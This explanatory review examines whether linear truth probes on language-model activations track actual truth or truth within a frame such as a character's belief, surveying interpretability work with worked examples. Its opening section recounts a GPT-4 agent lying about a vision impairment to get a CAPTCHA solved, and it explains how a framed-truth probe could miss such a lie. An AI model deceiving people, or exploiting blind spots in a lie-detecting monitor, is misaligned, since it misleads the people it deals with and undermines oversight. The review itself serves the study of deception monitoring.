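# Whether Truth Probes Can Be Fooled by Frame-Agnostic Representations in Language Models

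## Truth probes and the question of whose truth they read

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to score whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes mostly in the hope of catching a model that outputs something its internals represent as false. How well that can work depends on what "true" means for a system trained to continue other people's text. Different statements count as true in a novel, a mistaken memory and a news report, and a model that confused these contexts would continue all three badly.

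Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. Suppose a truth probe scores the statement "the cup is blue". Anyone building a lie detector wants a low score, because the cup is red. But a high score would also make sense if the text had just turned to Anna, because she believes the statement. The probe would then be measuring a real property of the statement, but not the one its builders intended.

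Steele and colleagues call the perspective from which a question is read a *frame*. Anna's belief is one frame and reality is another. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), adds counterfactual, fictional and temporal frames. In Anna's frame the cup's *attributed value* is blue, but its *actual value* is red. "Actual" here means what the text gives as fact or, for a statement about Paris, what the model learned in training. A statement has *framed truth* if it holds in the frame the context makes active, and *actual truth* if it holds in reality. The two are the same in an agreeing context but can differ in a conflicting context such as Anna's.

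The difference matters because people want to use probes to detect lies. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, open with a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent running on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's written reasoning revealed the lie, but a probe is meant for cases where there is no such reasoning to read. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that asking the model is no substitute, because a model that hallucinates or lies about the world can do the same about its beliefs. If the probe follows framed truth, it could score "I have a vision impairment" as true because the statement holds within the agent's cover story, and so miss the kind of lie it was built to catch.

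### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to that total. The residual stream at a token is therefore the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers at that token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The activations that a probe uses are usually the values of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

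The layers include attention heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream into a later token's. The vector at the last token of "the cup is blue" can therefore contain information about the colour, the cup, Anna, what Anna believes and what is actually true, and a probe has to isolate one of these.

The standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to inspect a network layer by layer. It multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights form a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

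One way to find a direction needs nothing but averages. Take the activations for many statements with known labels, average those for the true statements (μ⁺) and those for the false statements (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻  and  score(h) = θ · h

where h is the activation of a new statement and the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation, the dot product. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing; difference-of-means is the commoner name. In two dimensions, if true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), then θ is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5 and one of (1.2, 4) scores 2.4, on either side of the midpoint at 4. The second coordinate has no effect because the two groups did not differ there on average. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and anything that does differ on average between the two piles of statements goes into θ, whether or not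 the experimenter thought of it.

Logistic regression finds its direction by optimising weights w and an offset b so that σ(w · h + b) comes as close as possible to the labels, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two methods can disagree when some other feature overlaps with truth in the activations, because logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the overlap. The tilted direction separates the labelled examples better, but Marks and Tegmark show that it can be a worse guess at how the model itself encodes truth.

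Many probe results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", which helps when scores shift up or down between datasets. A value well below 0.5 means *inversion*, where the probe separates the two groups but tends to score false statements higher. An inverted probe contains plenty of information about truth, but its scores would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

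### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a good predictor of text needs some internal signal for whether the last statement was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while after the true version it is more likely to move on to other planets. To look for this signal, they assembled 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of the same table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

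The classifier's average accuracy was 71% on Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA-2-7b. Accuracy was only 54% when the same classifier used sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, and also when OPT itself was prompted with a few labelled examples. On 245 statements that OPT had generated, the classifier was only around 60% accurate, rising to about 70% with a better cut-off. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the classifier extracts the model's "internal belief", which is somewhat more than these results show. But they had good evidence that it was not just measuring how probable a sentence is. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", yet the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

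Marks and Tegmark wanted cleaner data and a simpler probe. They used templates to write statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, and which of two numbers is larger, then added negated versions and statements joined by "and" or "or". To find where a LLaMA-2 model stores the relevant information, they ran it on a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago. They then swapped in activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago" and made the statement true, and checked whether the model's output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They fitted their probes to one group of influential activations at the end of the statement, around its final punctuation mark.

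In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The two datasets share no wording, so the probes had found something fairly abstract. Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements along a line. They also stated a limit that later readers have tended to overlook. All their statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". The statements also stood alone, without a character who might hold a different view.

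Researchers still disagree about how general such directions are. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its accuracy fell from 82% on TruthfulQA to 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side in the same model, and that a probe trained on one kind of data picks up a blend of both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports further limits on universality.

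*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation of where a truth direction would come from. It shows that, in a small artificial model, one can form when true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, because telling them apart then helps the model predict the next words. The paper also reports a matching pattern in real pretrained models. The explanation is similar to Azaria and Mitchell's argument, and it doesn't settle whose truth a probe reads, because training would reward a signal about the kind of text under way, and that signal might track what is true in the world or what is true within the frame.

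### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

A probe with high accuracy shows that information is present in the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed the model uses what the probe finds. But a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends treating probe results as hypotheses and testing them by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

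Marks and Tegmark pushed a model's activations for false Spanish translations along the directions found by two kinds of probe. They measured how far the model moved towards labelling the translations TRUE, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is as much confidence as for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on city statements and their negations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. Ying and colleagues similarly found that their most general direction separated true from false in every domain they tried, but steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers.

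Whether the model uses the information a probe reads may not matter much for a monitor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that a safety filter only needs the information to be there. But it must be the right information, and evidence that the model uses it doesn't guarantee that. Pushing a free-standing statement along a direction should make the model print TRUE even if the direction carries framed truth.

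### What a truth score could be tracking

Besides actual and framed truth, a score could follow what the current speaker would say, which differs from what the speaker believes whenever the speaker is lying. It could also follow what an instruction asks for. Marks and Tegmark call this last case compliance and set it aside. Their example is a model that outputs that Paris is in Egypt when told to answer incorrectly. The table applies all of these possibilities to the statement "the cup is blue", which always follows the two opening sentences about Anna.

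| The text continues with | Actually true? | True in the active frame? | Would the speaker say it? | Does the request call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator reporting the facts, asked for the real colour | no | no | no | no |
| Anna, asked for an honest answer and giving one | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Anna, asked for an honest answer but out to mislead | no | yes | no | yes |
| An obedient assistant, told to give a wrong colour | no | no | yes | yes |

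No two columns match, so experiments can in principle tell the candidates apart, and some have begun to. Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and labelled the true ones as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on those labels reached an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to rank them in reverse. Most likely, actual truth was still readable under the pretence, and the probe partly learned it with the sign reversed by the labels.

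Other results make framed truth a serious candidate for what probes read. The same team found that probes trained on empirical facts transfer well to statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in Tolkien's story. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because there is no real Frodo to make the statement false, and it can be read as a plain fact about a book. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, meanwhile, gave "Harry Potter is real" a score of 0.002. More directly, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that truth probes' scores generally shift with the preceding text, sometimes even when that text should make no difference.

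The last candidate is likelihood, and the evidence on it is better. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements, where the more probable statement is often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. On the negated translations, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such data, while probes trained on truth often generalized to it. So a good truth probe measures more than likelihood. In Anna's case, likelihood is hard to rule out by intuition alone, because both colours have just appeared in the text and small changes of wording can favour either.

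### A colour is not a truth value

Truth probes score statements such as "the cup is red", which is true or false depending on whether the colour it names matches the cup's colour in some frame. Steele and colleagues instead study values, such as "red", which is one of many colours the cup could have. They swap a small part of the activations and check whether the model's answer changes from one colour to another. They found that a single store holds the colour for every frame, while a separate mechanism, acting at the question, selects whose colour the model outputs.

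They note that their method of reading out reality is close to the truth directions of earlier work, but unlike that work, they treat reality as one of several frames a question can select. If that is right, a model judging "the cup is blue" has to get the cup's colour from some frame before it can compare that colour with the statement. The statement would be true if the model used Anna's frame and false if it used reality. But the models in these experiments answered with colours and materials, not with "true" or "false", so any link between how a model stores values and what a truth probe measures is an inference that needs its own evidence.

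## How a model stores what is said to be so and what is so

A model that answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup must distinguish the two colours somewhere between the text and the answer. Steele and colleagues look for where this happens mostly by swapping activations between texts, because a probe can detect a colour in activations that don't affect the answer.

### Swapping activations between two texts

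The simplest swap is the *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. Suppose the base text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is", and the donor text has "red" in place of "blue". The experimenter runs the model on the donor text and saves the activation at one token and one layer. They then run the model on the base text, replace the activation at the same token and layer with the saved one, and let the later layers run. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", the replaced activation carried whatever determines the model's answer about the colour. Marks and Tegmark made this kind of swap when they replaced Chicago with Toronto.

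Replacing a whole activation is crude, because it also replaces everything else the token carries. Replacing single coordinates is often no better, because a network can spread one piece of information over many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It computes two hidden numbers and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8:

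h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

With inputs (0, 1) the hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, so the output is "false". With inputs (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true". If (0, 1) is the base and (1, 1) is the donor, copying over only the donor's first input should change the output to "true", because both inputs would then be 1. But copying the first hidden number, h₁, gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the output stays "false" because h₁ mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of hidden numbers by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Copying the first rotated coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which produces the correct output, "true".

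In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. It looks for k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, and copies only the part of the donor's activation that lies along them:

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the k directions and discards the rest. Training adjusts R by gradient descent over many pairs of texts so that the swap makes the donor's answer more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The k directions span a subspace, which is *low-rank* if k is small. Steele and colleagues mostly use eight directions or fewer, out of thousands of dimensions. They test the learned subspace on new pairs and compare it with random ones.

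*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to the large language model Alpaca and changed the method so that it also learns the number of directions.

DAS tests a hypothesis about how a network works, but researchers have to supply the hypothesis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for activations that correspond to its variables. They can misidentify a variable even when the test results are perfect. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping its values between inputs had the predicted effect every time. Closer analysis showed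 that the subspace encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

### Looking back for a character's belief

The work on slots and routers builds on an earlier account of how models retrieve beliefs from a story. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories and asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct what one character believes a container holds. In one example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does.

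Their explanation rests on the *lookback*, which resembles a pointer in a computer program. The model places one copy of a reference beside a piece of information and another at the later token where that information is used. An attention head at the later token matches the two copies and retrieves the information. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because it can leave labelled information in place without working out every possible answer in advance.

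For the question about Carla's cup, the process runs as follows:

1. Each character, object and drink gets an *ordering ID*, a marker for whether it came first or second. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. Copies of Carla's and the cup's ordering IDs reach the token "coffee" and sit beside the drink's own ordering ID.
3. The question names Carla and the cup again, so copies of their IDs also reach the last token. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and fetches the ID "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
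4. The ID "second drink" then points attention to the word "coffee" itself, which becomes the answer. This is the answer lookback.

One experiment strongly supports the last two steps. The donor story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so that its correct answer was the first drink, "tea". Swapping the donor's activation at the last token into the base run after layer 56 (of 80) changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if that activation already encoded the word. Swapping it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the correct answer in neither story. The swap had transferred the pointer "first drink", and the first drink in the base story was beer.

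When a story includes a sentence establishing that one character can observe another, the model also uses a *visibility lookback*. It forms a visibility ID at that sentence and uses it at later tokens to fetch information about the observed character. Prakash and colleagues could only partly identify this information, but it is probably the observed character's ordering ID.

In these stories each container holds only one drink throughout, so a character either knows the contents or doesn't, and if they don't, the right answer is "unknown". An appendix extends the mechanism to stories with false beliefs. But the main experiments do not test cases like Anna's cup, where the believed and actual contents of the same object differ.

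### One slot for believed and actual values

Steele and colleagues make the two values conflict. In their central test, the prompt states a belief and a fact about one object, then ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". The model completes the sentence with a colour.

The design blocks two shortcuts to the right answer. A model might repeat the last colour in the text, so the order of the clauses is random. It might also copy the only colour available, so the conflicting texts always contain two. The second precaution mattered in a related test, which asked what one character thinks another believes. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, needed a few worked examples to answer the question about reality at all. Those examples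 used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so the model could not learn from them which clause to copy.

These experiments use two kinds of belief. An *asserted* belief is stated in the text ("Anna believes the cup is blue"). A *derived* belief must be inferred from what the character saw, for instance when Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Switching which painter Carol sees changed the derived belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about who saw what left asserted beliefs unchanged in 100% and 95% of cases respectively. Steele and colleagues interpret the derivation as a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe, but the experiments show only that the answer depends on visibility and do not trace the circuit.

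The models nevertheless seem to store asserted and derived beliefs in largely the same place. The team trained one subspace to control asserted beliefs and another to control derived ones, then applied each to the other task. They measured the effect as a share of the subspace's range, which is how much further it moves the answer on its own task than a random subspace does. In the base models, each subspace recovered 74% to 97% of its range on the other task. But the eight-dimensional subspaces share only about three dimensions, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the subspace for asserted beliefs recovered only 47% of its range on derived ones.

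The results so far concern only beliefs. The important test was to train a subspace on the answer about Anna's belief and apply it to the answer about reality, and vice versa. If the model stored Anna's blue in a separate format, as "blue, according to Anna", a subspace for beliefs should have had little effect on the real colour. Instead, the paper reports transfer of 89–95% of the subspace's own range, although the average for OLMo-2-7B is slightly lower at 87%. Random subspaces reached 3%. With materials instead of colours, transfer was 94% in Qwen2.5-14B.

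| Model | Correct answers, belief / reality | Slot: transfer between belief and reality | Router: largest effect in the wrong frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% / 100% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 97% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% / 97% | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Steele and colleagues call this shared subspace the *value slot*, and describe it as *frame-agnostic* because its effect does not depend on whose value it holds. The slot is better understood as a common format than as a container for one value, since blue and red are both available to the model at once and the same few directions can change either.

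The paper's methods section places the swap at the answer token, but its results place it at the value token. This matters because a swap acting on a colour already on its way to the output would change any answer that names a colour, so independence from the frame would be expected however the model stored the colour. One result is evidence against this reading. In Qwen2.5-7B the transfer held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model, and the earliest of these is probably too early for the answer to have reached the last token. In Prakash and colleagues' much larger model, the answer reached that token only about 70% of the way through.

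### Routers select the frame

If the slot does not separate Anna's colour from the real one, something else must, and Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the query. They needed to change which frame the model answers from without supplying a colour, so they took activations from an *anchor*, a separate text about a different object in a different colour.

In one example, the main text says that the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The bare query "The cup is" normally gets "red", since all the models default to reality. The experiment then splices in a low-rank part of the activation from an anchor such as "Tom believes the box is green". The answer should become "green" if the splice carries a colour, or "blue" if it carries only the instruction to read a belief. The answer became the believed colour from the main text in 100% of cases. Splices from anchors about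 reality worked equally well in the other direction. A subspace that selects a frame in this way is called a *router*.

Belief and reality have different routers. Steele and colleagues applied each router to the other's task and divided its effect by the correct router's effect. They counted the routers as separate if this ratio was at most 0.30. The highest ratio in any run was 0.28, and the two subspaces were nearly perpendicular. The team set the threshold before running Mistral and OLMo-2 but not before running Qwen, so meeting it is weaker evidence for Qwen. Mistral and OLMo-2 were well below the threshold, with ratios of 0.00 and 0.01.

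A swap can succeed by pushing the model into a state it never enters on its own. To check for this, the team ran the model normally, with no donor, and removed only the component of the activation that lay in the matching router. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6% to 0%, and correct answers about reality fell from 100% to 2.2%. The model tended towards the other frame's value instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 60% to 0% for beliefs and from 77% to 2% for reality. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the wrong router, had little effect. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model uses the routers in ordinary processing.

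One control failed in the Qwen models. Splicing a belief anchor into a query that already asks for a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to anchors that produce slightly unusual activations. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

The router may be part of a lookback. A lookback needs a pointer at the query that specifies where to fetch from, and the router could be the part of that pointer that specifies the frame. Steele and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since that would require intervening on how attention heads match queries to earlier tokens.

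### Fiction, counterfactuals and the past

In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues asked whether a model handles beliefs in a special way or uses one mechanism for every kind of non-actual frame. They used short texts in which a cup is, for example, blue in reality and green in a painting, followed by a neutral sentence that mentions the cup again. Other versions replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, yesterday, a possibility, or "if things were different". At the final mention of the cup in Qwen2.5-3B, probes recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

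To test for a shared mechanism, the team trained an eight-dimensional subspace to switch the answer for one kind of frame and applied it unchanged to the others. They report a transfer index that is 0 if the subspace does no better than a random one and 1 if it works as well as on its own frame:

index = (effect on the other frame − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on its own frame − effect of a random subspace)

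The index averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.7 or higher would count as one shared mechanism. Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just met that threshold, and some individual runs of both fell below it. Paintings transferred less well than other frames in all three models. A subspace trained on the past also controlled the future in 81% to 90% of cases.

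Different frames share a router, but belief and reality have separate ones. The authors explain that routers are shared among marked frames, which the text has to signal with a phrase such as "in the painting", but are separate between a marked frame and reality, the default. Whether two ordinary marked frames have separable routers when tested against each other remains open.

For nested frames such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the model reused the value slot of Alice's present belief (a transfer of at least 0.90) but had a new router, which had no effect on questions about what she believes now. The same pattern appeared for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside a belief. With "Alice might believe", however, models often failed to distinguish this possibility from her actual belief and gave the same colour for both.

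The experiments also tested the difference-of-means direction, the simplest way to build a truth probe. Swapping along the average difference between painting and reality changed the answer in 58% of cases, exactly as often as swapping along a random direction. A single direction learned with DAS reached 88%, and four reached 100%. Because random directions scored so high, much of the raw effect was leakage, and only the margin above 58% counts. The difference-of-means result shows that a direction can separate two conditions on average and still give no more control over the answer than a random direction. This does not contradict Marks and Tegmark's success in steering with difference-of-means, because the direction here separated two frames rather than true and false statements.

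A further experiment separated the value a model reports from the value it uses for inference. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the colour that Qwen2.5-3B reported and another to change the person it named. The colour subspace always changed the reported colour and never changed the person. The person subspace always changed the person, but it also changed the colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases, and Pythia-2.8b could not apply the rule. The Qwen figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that changing the colour a model reports need not change what it infers from the object's colour. It is unclear whether a true-or-false judgement would draw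 on the reported value or the one used for inference.

"Slot" also suggests more permanent storage than these models seem to have. When a text described two objects and later mentioned one of them, that object's colours were only slightly easier to read at the later mention than the other object's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model apparently goes back to the original words when a question requires it, which fits the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe.

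### The frame is still readable

The model's activations at the word "blue" indicate whether the colour is Anna's belief or a fact. Steele and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell colours in belief clauses from colours in reality clauses. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28. With shuffled labels it was near chance. This is expected, since attention can carry information from "believes" or "in reality" forward to the colour word from the first layer onwards.

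Both findings can be true because the swap tests only the few directions that control the colour, which work the same way in both frames, while the probe can also use all the other directions. The frame is therefore marked in the activation as a whole but not in the value slot, so a truth probe that reads the whole activation could in principle pick up the frame along with the value. The perfect score comes from only one model and short, regular sentences, and scores may be lower in ordinary prose.

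Earlier work had found that a character's belief and the true state of affairs can be read separately from a model's representations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories from BigToM, a set of tests of reasoning about other minds. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story and has two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether Noor believes it. The labels conflict only when Noor misses the swap.

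Zhu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each label on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads contained information about both labels, which allowed the team to find a direction for "Noor believes it but it is false". Pushing activations along this direction raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Pushing along the direction for Noor's belief alone had almost no effect.

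*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, this time with the residual stream. Actual truth was readable with at least 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and usually from the first layers. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, with about 60% accuracy in Pythia-12B and 80% in Llama-2-13B. Further training to follow instructions raised accuracy in the smaller models by up to 29 percentage points. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so overfitting alone does not explain the results.

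The near-perfect figures for actual truth deserve some suspicion. In Noor's story the milk changes in both versions, so the statement that names the later milk is always the true one. A probe could score well by detecting which milk came last, and the success of such a tiny model makes this shortcut plausible. Shuffling the labels would not expose it. Steele and colleagues randomized the clause order, which guards against the shortcut and is one reason to give their results more weight even though they tested fewer models.

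Bortoletto and colleagues found that the readings of characters' beliefs were also fragile. Random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant second statement, lowered their accuracy, while accuracy for actual truth stayed at about 95% or higher. Steering could still improve the answers, and it raised Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy on false beliefs from 56% to 94%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the decoding result to models that take in video, where both the character's perspective and the all-knowing one can again be decoded from some attention heads.

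### How far the swaps can be trusted

Most of the causal evidence for slots and routers comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and from very short texts about coloured objects. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of templates is a limitation, and they did not test natural prose in either of their papers. In the companion paper, they report that much larger models, such as GPT-4o, answer questions about several frames without error, but they could not inspect those models' activations.

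The mismatch in model size between the two papers is more awkward. The belief paper treats 7 billion parameters as the smallest size at which the mechanism can be studied, partly because Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B could not reliably infer a character's belief from what the character saw. The companion paper's transfer results across fiction, belief and time come from those same three models. Its tests are easier, because they state the value outright and avoid restating colours near the answer, so the results may well hold, but they would be more convincing in a model that passes the belief paper's harder test.

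Another objection applies to DAS in general. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any neural network to any algorithm. A successful match would then reveal nothing about how the network works. DAS training might likewise find a subspace that changes the answer when edited, even though the model does not otherwise use it.

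Steele and colleagues reply that their map is linear, whereas the proof depends on maps that need not be linear. They also count only the margin over random subspaces. They add that a subspace fitted only to change answers about beliefs had no obvious reason to change answers about reality too, or to work for derived beliefs after training on asserted ones. Finally, the ablation shows that removing the routers destroys the correct answers even when nothing comes in from a donor.

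This answers the objection well for the routers but less completely for the value slot. The belief paper reports no matching ablation for the slot, and any subspace that controls the colour just before output should also transfer between frames. The evidence that something selects the frame at the query is therefore stronger than the evidence that a single shared store feeds it.

Neither paper trains a truth probe or measures whether the truth directions from earlier work overlap with the slot or the reality router. Both leave open whether any of these states amounts to a belief. The closest thing to a truth probe is a probe that Zhu and colleagues trained to classify the statement about Noor's milk as true or false. It often succeeded on plain statements in contexts where belief and fact could conflict, but its training data included the correct labels for those conflicts.

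## Why a probe trained where the two agree cannot tell them apart

Suppose someone trains a truth probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labelling each one 1 if it is actually true and 0 if it is false. No character in these texts holds a different view, so each statement has the same truth value in the active frame as in reality, and labels for framed truth would be identical. Because training uses only the activations and labels, it would produce the same weights whichever property the experimenter meant to label.

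*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls it *perfect aliasing* when two candidate labels agree on every training item. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does a held-out test set of similar statements, because the labels agree there too. Only items on which the labels differ can show which property the probe follows.

The direction that training produces depends on how strongly the activations carry each property. The experimenter did not choose those strengths and usually doesn't know them, so we can't conclude that the probe follows framed truth.

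### A worked example

In a toy model, activations have only two coordinates. The first is a if the statement is actually true and 0 otherwise. The second is b if the statement is true in the active frame and 0 otherwise. The two directions are at right angles, so the model represents the two kinds of truth completely separately.

In an agreeing context a true statement has the activation (a, b) and a false one has (0, 0). A difference-of-means probe trained on such contexts is therefore

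θ = (a, b) − (0, 0) = (a, b)

It gives true statements a score of a² + b² and false ones a score of 0. In a conflicting context, a statement that is actually true is false in the frame, so its activation is (a, 0) and its score is a². A statement that is actually false has the activation (0, b) and scores b². The gap between true and false statements is then

agreeing: a² + b²  and  conflicting: a² − b²

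With a = 1 and b = 2, the gaps are 5 and −3. The table lists the individual scores and those of a probe trained on equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting items.

| Context | Actually true? | Activation | Score, trained on agreeing contexts | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Agreeing | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicting | yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
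| Conflicting | no | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |

The probe trained on agreeing contexts puts more weight on the wrong coordinate, so it ranks every conflicting pair in the wrong order and has an AUROC of 0. The first coordinate still separates true from false perfectly in all four rows. Someone who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the facts, or was hiding them.

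Whether the probe inverts depends on which signal is stronger. If a were 2 and b were 1, the gap in conflicting contexts would be 3, and the probe would work everywhere even though its training data would be just as ambiguous. If a and b were equal, the probe would score at chance in conflicting contexts.

Balanced training works because framed truth cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. The true statements now average (1, 1) and the false ones (0, 1), so the difference is (1, 0) and the gap is 1 in both kinds of context. But once the activations contain some noise, the balanced probe will look worse than the other probe on any benchmark made up of agreeing contexts, because it doesn't use framed truth, which helps separate true statements from false ones there.

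A difference-of-means probe needs more than a handful of conflicting training items to stop inverting. If a share p of the training items comes from agreeing contexts, the probe's direction is (a, (2p − 1)b). With the numbers above, the gap in conflicting contexts is 5 − 8p, so the probe inverts until conflicting items make up more than 37.5% of the training set. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the proportions. On linearly separable data, it moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the hardest examples rather than the averages. Here even one conflicting item would eventually turn the probe's direction to (1, 0).

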